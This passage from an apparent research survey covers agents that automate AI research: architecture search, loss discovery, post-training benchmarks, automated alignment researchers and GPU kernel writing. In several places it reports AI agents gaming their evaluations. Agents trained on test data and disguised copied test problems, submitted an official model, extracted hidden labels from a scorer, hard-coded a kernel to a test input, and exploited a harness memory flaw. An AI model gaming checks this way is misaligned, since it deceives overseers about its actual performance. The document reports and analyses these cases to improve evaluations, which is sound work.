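Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored designs on text prediction alone, much as autoresearch does. The winning design was better on one of two text collections but worse on the other, and also worse at common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Success on a retrieval task depends on a few answer tokens, which hardly affect an average over a whole text. Giving the agents different backgrounds also seemed to help. Without them, the best design's lead over the baseline on the search's combined score was about half as large, though one search with the backgrounds and one without are weak evidence.

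### A menu written by the language model

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* combines writing code freely with searching a menu of options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes complete networks and revises them based on their scores, for up to 160 trials. It then replaces parts of the best network with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

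The final networks beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks, and they beat the expert's design on all 10 tasks that have one in the benchmark. Before any conventional search, Claude's own designs beat the published baselines on 10 of the 17. The advantage came mainly from the architecture, not from the training settings Claude chose with it. On CIFARTile, an image task, 160 trials that tuned only the training settings of Claude's first network reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while 160 trials that also changed the architecture reduced it to 11.2%.

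The main results come from one run per task and overstate how much the conventional search contributed. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the search cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7% in the single run, but over ten runs the average fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. The researchers ran six tasks ten times each. With the search, results improved significantly on three tasks and were slightly worse on average on the other three.

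Random search over the slots did about as well as evolution, and each won on three of the six tasks. With 160 trials, random search reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile. In einspace, the older system with a hand-written search space, 1,000 random trials had only reached 69.1%. So the language model's main contribution was writing a good first design and a set of options from which even random choices often worked. Similarly, in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent (2026)*, the largest improvement came from the version that left the fewest decisions to the language model.

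A menu can also leave out an important option. On a fluid-flow task, all of Sonnet's alternatives for the most important layers kept the same central operation, so the search had nothing useful to choose there. Claude Opus included a different operation, and the search selected it. The conference abstract of *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* called this division of labour robust, but the full paper reports that weaker models sometimes wrote menus with defective parts. With the open model Qwen3.6, searching the menu made the result worse on five of six tasks.

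### Copying a good example

Language models have read about many successful networks, so a good proposal from one may be little more than a copy. Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement*, measured the contribution of copying separately from that of the language model. They asked a language model to improve a poor image classifier, with or without a better network of the same family in the prompt. They also copied the better network's training settings directly, without using a language model.

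On CIFAR-10, the best result with DeepSeek-Coder was 24.0% without the example and 50.5% with it. Copying the example directly gave 42.7%, so copying accounts for 18.7 of the 26.5 percentage points gained, and the language model's adaptation accounts for the other 7.8. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, copying had no effect because the copied learning rate was far too low for a network that had barely begun to learn. The language model adapted the settings and reached 78.8%.

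These scores come from a single pass through the data. The lead on SVHN nearly disappeared after five passes, when the settings proposed with the example reached 89.6% and those proposed without it reached 89.4%. The gain on CIFAR-10 lasted, but it may simply come from smaller batches. The winning settings used batches of 64 images instead of 512, which allows eight times as many updates per pass. Another language model, OlympicCoder, did better without the example on both datasets.

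The study provides more evidence about settings than about architectures, since the largest gains left the network's structure unchanged. Its direct-copy test would also be useful in architecture searches. ASI-Arch's agents had notes on 100 papers, and comparing their designs with one that simply combined the best published parts would show how much the agents added.

### Comparisons with human designs

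Random edits are too weak a baseline for searches over free-form code, because most of them break the program. A better baseline is to sample the same number of designs from the same language model without showing it any results. EvoPrompting and the evolutionary search at Stanford both beat this baseline, so feedback from experiments helps.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents arrange known building blocks into language models. At a billion parameters, two of the resulting designs were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than Llama 3.2, an open model that Meta released in 2024. But in *Composer*, Acun et al. (2026) had already improved on Llama 3.2 by up to about 2% with a conventional search. The agents' designs also outperformed Composer's, by a smaller margin that better measures what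 the agents added. When Pepe and colleagues asked agents to write new attention mechanisms in unrestricted code, the results fell 2.3% and 2.6% short of the best human designs on two tests with long inputs.

Agents can now improve on good human architectures at small and medium sizes, usually by a few percent. None of these studies reports that a frontier model uses an architecture designed by a language model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether one does, because the leading companies publish little about the architectures of their strongest models. The largest designs that Pepe and colleagues produced with agents have 3 billion parameters, so a company would still have to test whether the gain holds in a much larger model.

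## Searching for loss functions and post-training recipes

Language models have also searched for better ways to post-train a model. Such a search can change the loss function, the training examples and the rewards. Validation loss is a poor guide to how an assistant behaves, so the search needs a different score.

### DiscoPOP

In preference learning, people or another model compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The standard method in 2024 was direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. Let a be the logarithm of the factor by which the preferred response has become more likely since then, and b the same for the rejected response. DPO's loss for the pair is

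L(x) = ln(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(a − b)

The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start of training, x is 0 for every pair and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Other decreasing functions of x could also work, and people had already tried several, such as a straight line that goes flat once x is large enough.

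Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 look for more. GPT-4 saw some known losses with their scores and wrote a new one as a short function in Python. A program checked that the function ran, post-trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, and scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. The score went back into the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote the next function. The search tried about 100 losses. The one that the researchers named DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential:

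L(x) = (1 − w) ln(1 + e^(−x)) + w e^(−x), where w = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

The weight w is close to 0 when x is well below zero and close to 1 when x is well above it. A pair on which the model has moved the wrong way therefore gets mostly the DPO loss, and a pair on which it has moved the right way gets mostly the exponential loss. The exponential is steeper, so it keeps moving the model in the right direction more strongly than DPO would. At x = 0.5, its slope is 0.61 in magnitude, compared with 0.38 for DPO.

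| x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The switch between the two halves creates a bump in the loss, which rises with x from about −0.12 to 0.07. Every pair starts inside this range, at x = 0. If only a pair's own gradient affected it, x would fall to −0.12 and stay there, with the rejected response slightly favoured. A person who noticed this would probably have smoothed out the bump. The models trained well anyway, presumably because updates for other pairs move most pairs past it.

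DiscoPOP's gain over DPO was small. On MT-Bench, the score rose from 7.89 to 7.92. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search had not used, the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's rose from 11.2% to 13.2%, with a standard error of about one percentage point on each figure. Lu and colleagues also found that training with DiscoPOP could fail to converge when β was very small or very large, probably because the search had used only β = 0.05.

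### PostTrainBench

DiscoPOP's search rewrote one function in a recipe otherwise set by people. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) left the whole recipe to a language-model agent. The agent receives a base model that has only been pretrained, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the test's questions, changing the scoring code or submitting a different model. Another language model inspects the agent's code and data for cheating, and a flagged run receives the base model's score.

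Each of the 28 tasks pairs one of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with one of seven tests. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model scored 0% on a first check. Claude collected 203,178 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, but the training run timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then trained for two passes on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3% shortly before time ran out. Of the total cost, $4.62 was for Claude.

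Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall. The table compares the models that Opus 4.6 post-trained with the base models and the developers' official post-trained versions.

| Average over four models (%) | Function calling | School maths | Python | Science | Competition maths | All seven tests, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
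| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 23.2 |
| Official version | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 51.1 |

Claude tripled the base models' average, but the base models already scored 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples (second row). Claude's lead over that score comes entirely from function calling, which requires a model to turn a request into a correctly written call to another program. On the other six tests taken together, the models Claude trained did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples.

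A base model often gives the right answer in the wrong form, and a short round of training can fix that. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily. They thought getting near the official models' scores would probably take reinforcement learning, training on the output of stronger models, or a new method.

The agents rarely tried any of these. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers with the ordinary next-token loss. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always with GRPO as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. One agent tried DPO once. Agents kept revising their data and settings rather than changing the method, and one wrote ten versions of the same training script. Many also stopped early, and Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two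 or three hours. When Rank and colleagues gave agents twenty hours, they often stopped before the tenth hour.

In three cases, an agent beat the official model:

| Model and test | Agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B, function calling | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science | 33% | 31% |

The science result could easily be luck, since two points on a 448-question multiple-choice test is less than the standard error of the difference. The function-calling differences are much larger. Of the two, the SmolLM3 result is more interesting because its developer, Hugging Face, had trained the official version for tool use. Still, the official models also have to chat, reason and behave safely in many situations, while each of the agent's models only had to do well on one test.

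The 89% is also in some doubt because the agent that scored it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself, apparently because Hugging Face stores the test questions under the label "train". It did this with three of the four base models over 12 runs. The judge should have reduced those scores to the base model's, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

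Some of the cheating was clearly deliberate. Among the agents added later in the study, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times. Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. In one run, it copied test problems and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to see. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the science test ten times in its training data and included a code comment saying the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training one model and submitted the official version instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so a high score did not depend on cheating.

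Scores on the full benchmark rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 about half a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports on newer models with a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite. It allows five hours and covers three base models and four tests. The score is

(trained model − base model) / (official model − base model)

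with anything above 1 counted as 1. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and the mid-sized Terra both did better than GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments in the time available. But OpenAI found that they often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design a full recipe for different models and goals. With more reasoning, they sometimes fitted the model too closely to the intermediate evaluation, which lowered the final score.

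### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic used a similar fraction to score agents on a problem from alignment research. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, those people will give them some wrong training signals. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The strong model should learn to do the task well without copying the weak model's mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

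PGR = (strong model trained with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes as among the most promising from earlier work. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. They shared their findings on a forum and could download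 one another's code. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The difference is large, but the people tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose methods, and even random seeds, by their results on the test data. Still, the comparison shows that spending $18,000 on agents produced a much better score than a week of skilled tuning.

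People also influenced the search by giving each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the final PGR was lower. Si and colleagues had seen a similar narrowing when they trained a model to propose ideas. But more detailed guidance hurt performance. In development runs, agents did better with no prescribed workflow, because they could test an idea using little compute before committing to a full training run. A long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also slowed progress, since many of them sounded sensible but did not work.

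Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new data, where the model had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method worked on both kinds of problem. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

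The production test used a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. It treats the weak model's labels as noisy evidence and combines them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives a 70% chance that response A is better, but the weak label says B. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the weak model says B 80% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

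(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.54

so the corrected label leans towards A. The method trains the strong model on such corrected labels, uses its new predictions to improve the estimates of the weak model's errors, and repeats the process once more.

Wen and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and data about how helpful responses were. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The model's probabilities on these comparisons were too close to 50% to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model had given A a 50% probability, the combined probability of A would be only 0.33 and the weak label would stand. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these probabilities poorly, since they only tried a forced choice between two letters, without any reasoning first. We can infer little from this failure about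 the method with the highest PGR, which they did not report trying in production.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On code, they wrote and ran tests for the solutions. They also recovered hidden labels from the scoring system by submitting both possible answers for an uncertain example and checking which gave the higher PGR. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. Because such tricks can raise the score, the results on new data are better evidence than the 0.97.

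### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

The models in these experiments were small, and nobody planned to release them. GPT-5.6 Luna, in contrast, is an OpenAI product, the fastest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. When OpenAI launched them in July 2026, it announced that Sol, another of the three, had post-trained Luna autonomously.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researcher asked Sol to find the right training configurations, pick suitable GPUs, start the training script and verify that everything was running correctly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

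Two days after the system card appeared, another OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, gave a narrower account of what Sol had done. He said that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol, and that Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu still called this "a huge deal" and estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes Nikola Jurkovic's reply to the announcement; he also understood that OpenAI had given Sol "a small task".

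People had already developed the recipe, chosen its data and rewards, pretrained Luna and decided what kind of assistant it should be. Sol did the engineering needed to adapt a working recipe from one model to another. That work is valuable in a company that trains models in several sizes, and it is closer to real AI development than anything in PostTrainBench. But PostTrainBench requires building a recipe from scratch, which the Luna job did not. Liu's two weeks measure the labour saved, but they don't show whether people would have adapted the recipe better.

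According to the system card, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it classifies dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on an internal index of research tasks, The Decoder reports, and was clearly better at finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, though it solved only some of the hard ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

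### Goals that are hard to score

How well agents can search for a post-training recipe is limited by how well the results can be scored. Function calling is close to an ideal target, because a program can check every call exactly and a small model can learn the required format in a few hours. Competition mathematics also has exact answers, but the models Opus 4.6 trained solved only 5% of those problems, probably because a few hours of fine-tuning cannot teach a small model much mathematics.

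Creative writing has no exact answer, so PostTrainBench uses GPT-5 mini as the judge. The models that Opus 4.6 post-trained scored 7.8% on this test, against 70.2% for the official models. PostTrainBench Lite leaves out both tests that need a judge, creative writing and medical advice, as well as the science test. This makes its scores easier to trust, but it tests less of what an assistant has to do.

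Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas and trying them out to designing good evaluations. Their attempt to stop agents from cheating by limiting submissions for scoring shows how difficult that is. The limit worked only when it was extremely strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. A production recipe also has to run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

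Larger tests would come closer to real post-training but cost much more. OpenRSI, an open project that is building tests of AI research agents, plans one on reinforcement learning in five domains with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. One run would take 20,864 H100-hours, about 2,000 times PostTrainBench's ten. It would cost roughly $52,000 to $63,000 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume. Few groups could afford enough runs to tell whether a difference between two agents' results was due to chance.

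## Writing faster GPU code

A new GPU kernel is much easier to score than a post-training recipe. It has to produce the same numbers as the existing code in less time, and a program can check both in seconds without training a model. At five seconds per trial, an agent could run 720 trials an hour, compared with the twelve that autoresearch allows.

Good kernels are also scarce, because writing them takes a lot of expertise. FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention, appeared five years after the Transformer. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers needed two years after the release of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs to adapt FlashAttention to them.

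### What makes a kernel slow

A GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. Suppose it moves 3 terabytes a second and does 60 trillion operations a second. One kernel adds a constant to each of a billion 4-byte numbers, and a second kernel then replaces the negative results with zero. Each kernel reads 4 gigabytes and writes 4 gigabytes, which takes 2.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. A single kernel that does both steps before writing anything back needs 2.7 milliseconds instead of 5.3. Combining kernels this way is called fusion, and it is one of the most common ways to speed up a model.

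Parts of the GPU can also go unused. If a GPU has 132 processors and a kernel divides its work into 133 equal pieces, the last piece needs a second round in which 131 processors do nothing. Modern NVIDIA GPUs also have Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, and a kernel that doesn't use them can be several times slower.

The third source of delay is starting the kernel, which takes a few microseconds. That hardly matters for a large matrix multiplication, but a language model generating one token at a time may start hundreds of tiny kernels per token. At 5 microseconds each, starting 300 kernels takes 1.5 milliseconds, possibly longer than the calculations.

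These factors interact, and the best compromise depends on the GPU and the size of the matrices. Trying a version is often quicker than predicting its speed.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes an evolutionary search that Google DeepMind used on its own training code. The user provides a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an `evaluate` function that returns one or more scores. The system keeps every scored program in a database. For each trial, it picks a parent program and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also contain instructions, research papers, and advice that a language model wrote and that evolves in a separate database.

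The language model outputs edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, generated many of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro generated fewer but better ones. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, so that a bad program fails before using much computing time. A promising program can receive around 100 hours of computing.

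AlphaEvolve keeps its programs varied by combining islands, as in FunSearch, with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that can distinguish the kinds. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. The search did clearly worse on two mathematical problems when the model always started from the original program, but Novikov and colleagues did not repeat this test on kernels.

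The kernel they worked on multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It divides the matrices into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. Multiplying two n × n matrices with square tiles of side t requires reading about

2n³ / t

numbers from main memory, so doubling the side of the tile halves the traffic. But a tile that is too large doesn't fit, and the best shape also depends on the surrounding operations and on details of the compiler. Engineers could search for the best tiles for each matrix size, which interrupts their work whenever a size changes, or write a rule that chooses tiles for any size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule.

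The evaluator timed each rule on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, with matrix sizes collected from people who used the kernel. Half of the sizes guided the search, and the rest were used to test the result. A rule could change only the tiles, so it couldn't gain speed by changing what the kernel calculated. The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and Google put that rule into production. Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days instead of several months of engineering, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, gives the engineering time as weeks.

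AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% for a model already in use. It edited code that a compiler had generated and already optimized, which engineers rarely modify. Edits could change the kernel's output, so the system compared every version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

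The 23% and the 1% together show how much of Gemini's training time the kernel used. If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel takes 18.7% less time. For this to save 1% of the total time, the kernel's original share of that time, f, must be 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 4.3%. The 1% is rounded, and a true saving of 0.5% to 1.5% would put f between about 3% and 8% with s = 1.23. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a Transformer, so most of it presumably ran through other code.

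If the kernel takes up 5.3% of the training time, speeding it up can't save more than that. Making it twice as fast would save 2.7%, and making it ten times as fast would save 4.8%. Repeating the same 23% speedup also saves less each time. After the first, the kernel takes up about 4.4% of the shorter run, so a second would save 0.8%.

A 1% saving is still worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and developers can use the rule again in the next run. But cutting training time in half would take 69 successive savings of 1%, which would have to come from many different parts of the code.

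AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so this improvement fed back into the system that found it, unlike the changes to nanochat. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say each feedback cycle takes months.

### What AlphaEvolve has done since

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google DeepMind's review of the system's first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system has become a regular tool in TPU design. The system also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, taking two days instead of months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers while improving the model.

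Klarna's gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, but it covers a whole training program rather than one kernel, and the review doesn't report how well people had tuned the original program. Google had a strong incentive to tune Gemini's training carefully beforehand. The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 remains the best evidence of how much AlphaEvolve has reduced it.

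Researchers have also studied matrix multiplication as a mathematical problem. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite a program that searches for a better bound on how the number of operations grows with matrix size. Each trial took about five hours on one GPU, and the researchers verified the final bound in exact arithmetic. Such results concern extremely large matrices and don't make today's kernels faster.

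### KernelBench and its first scores

Google's results come from a few pieces of code that its engineers chose. KernelBench, the benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, tests language models on 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 whole networks. The model receives ordinary code in PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, and has to write a faster version. The benchmark compares the two outputs on five random inputs and times both programs. The main score is

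fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks)

so fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the model beat PyTorch.

In February 2025, the best models did so on fewer than 20% of tasks when they had one attempt. Many kernels crashed or gave wrong answers. When models received error messages and timings, the best scores rose from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on sequences of operations, but only from 12% to 18% on whole networks. More attempts also helped. With 100 attempts, DeepSeek-V3's score on sequences rose from 4% to 37%, though it solved none of the tasks in a group of 34 convolution tasks.

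### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In the same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and an evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Sakana reported very large speed-ups, but outside users who reran the kernels soon found that some of the gains were not real. A flaw in how the test harness handled memory had let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the whole calculation. Sakana acknowledged the problem and began correcting the harness and its claims.

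It is easy to build a harness with this kind of flaw. For example, a harness might run the PyTorch version first, save a copy of the answer, and release the memory that held the original. The new kernel's output may then be assigned the same block of memory, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that writes nothing would then appear to produce a perfect result in almost no time. The search can come to exploit this flaw by accident, because it keeps the highest-scoring kernels and prompts the language model for more like them.

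Running the new kernel in a separate process or filling the output memory with invalid values beforehand would prevent this particular leak. A more general check is to compare the measured time with the minimum the hardware allows. On the GPU in the earlier example, a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes can't finish in less than 2.7 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds must be a mistake. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models, measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware's limit rather than how much faster it is than existing software.

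Some KernelBench tasks could be solved without doing the computation they were meant to test. One type took the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. The average of n outputs is therefore 1/n whatever the input, so a kernel that just returns this constant is correct but doesn't demonstrate skill in writing GPU code. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR removed 43 tasks for this and similar defects when it re-evaluated the benchmark.

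### KernelBench scores in 2026

Scores on the original benchmark are now high. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) uses an evolutionary search that gives the model the errors, timings and hardware details from each run. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the baseline on 77% of tasks, according to Wizwand's page of collected results, *Kernel Generation on KernelBench AVG Level-1 2 3*. In the comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), the best specialised systems beat PyTorch on 96% to 100% of the sequence tasks. The same comparison includes Sakana's system, which had a much smaller average speed-up of 1.36.

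A few enormous speed-ups can dominate an ordinary average, and they are also the ones most likely to come from a flaw. KernelBlaster, one system in that comparison, had an average speed-up of 10.2 but a geometric mean of only 2.6.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons to distrust the high scores. First, the original benchmark ran PyTorch without TF32, a setting that lets Tensor Cores multiply matrices at slightly lower precision and that users can switch on with one line of code. A model that did little more than use the Tensor Cores therefore appeared to have written a much faster kernel. Second, all the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that recognised the size of the test input and simply returned the input, and it passed with a 374-fold speed-up.

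Zhang and colleagues made the PyTorch baseline fairer by switching on TF32, and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. They gave seven models five separate attempts at each task and counted the fastest correct kernel. GPT-5.5 did best, but its geometric mean speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. Nearly all of the drop on the sequence tasks came from the fairer baseline, while the hidden tests also contributed substantially on single operations.

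| Tasks on which the model beat PyTorch (%) | Single operations | Sequences | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt (Ouyang and colleagues) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1, one attempt (Ouyang and colleagues) | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, best of five, stricter tests (Zhang and colleagues) | 52 | 65 | 32 |

The table mixes different GPUs and numbers of attempts, but GPT-5.5 did much better than the older models even though it was compared with a faster baseline. The mean of 0.88 makes its kernels look less useful than they are. If one kernel is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and another is half as fast, their geometric mean is 0.87, but an engineer would use the first and keep PyTorch for the second. The engineer would also have to check memory, since 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use.

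None of the seven models could see how its kernel had performed and then revise it, so these results provide little evidence about agents. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* (March 2026), Yi used instructions adapted from autoresearch to have agents attempt an exercise that Anthropic had set for job applicants. The task is to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated machine. After two hours of work, the best people had programs that ran in about 1,790 cycles. GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 in about the same time and later 1,347, and Claude Opus 4.6 brought that down to 1,280. People with more time have done substantially better than 1,363, but Anthropic doesn't publish their record, so it isn't clear how close the agents came. The simulated machine is also much simpler than a real GPU.

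### Claude Fable's single kernel

KernelBench-Mega, a newer benchmark by a different developer, asks for a much larger piece of work. The agent has to speed up the code with which a language model writes text, ideally by fusing everything into one "megakernel" that starts once per token. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, Clark, in *Import AI 464*, reports these results against an optimized PyTorch baseline:

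| Model | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 18.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.34 |

Fable's program was the only one that really used a single launch per token, while the other high-scoring entries used between 4 and 14. Merging the last few launches is difficult because the program itself then has to coordinate all the GPU's processors, making each part wait for the results it needs. Fable's result is therefore good evidence that a language model can now design a complicated kernel as well as tune one.

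Much of Fable's factor of 18.71 probably reflects how slow the PyTorch baseline was, so it doesn't show that a company could serve its models 18 times as fast. *MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that automatically turns a model into a megakernel. According to the abstract, the compiler reduced the time to produce an answer by a factor of up to 1.7 compared with existing systems for serving language models, which people have already tuned heavily. The models and GPUs differ, so this factor isn't directly comparable with Fable's.

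AMD's *AgentKernelArena* shows a similar gap within one benchmark. The best agent made 20 isolated kernels 9.04 times as fast on average, but made four tasks from rocPRIM, AMD's own library of basic GPU operations, only 1.20 times as fast. Four tasks is a very small sample, but experts had already optimized that library, as they have much of the code that frontier companies run. The 1.20 is therefore a better guide than the 9.04 to how much an agent could speed up that code.

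## Comparing agents with the human record at training a small model fast

The NanoGPT speedrun tests agents on a whole training program that experts have already optimized. People have been competing to make it faster since 2024, and they publish the code and date of every record. Researchers can therefore start an agent from any record and compare its progress with what people achieved from there.

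### The contest for time and the contest for steps

Si and colleagues took their pretraining task from a contest to train a small model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took that target from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which needed 45 minutes to reach it. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the kernels and almost everything else, but not the training and validation tokens. A 2.77-minute run in January 2025 was faster than the record but didn't count, because it used a better tokenizer. Contestants also have to repeat their run enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

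| Date | Record | Times as fast as the first entry | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
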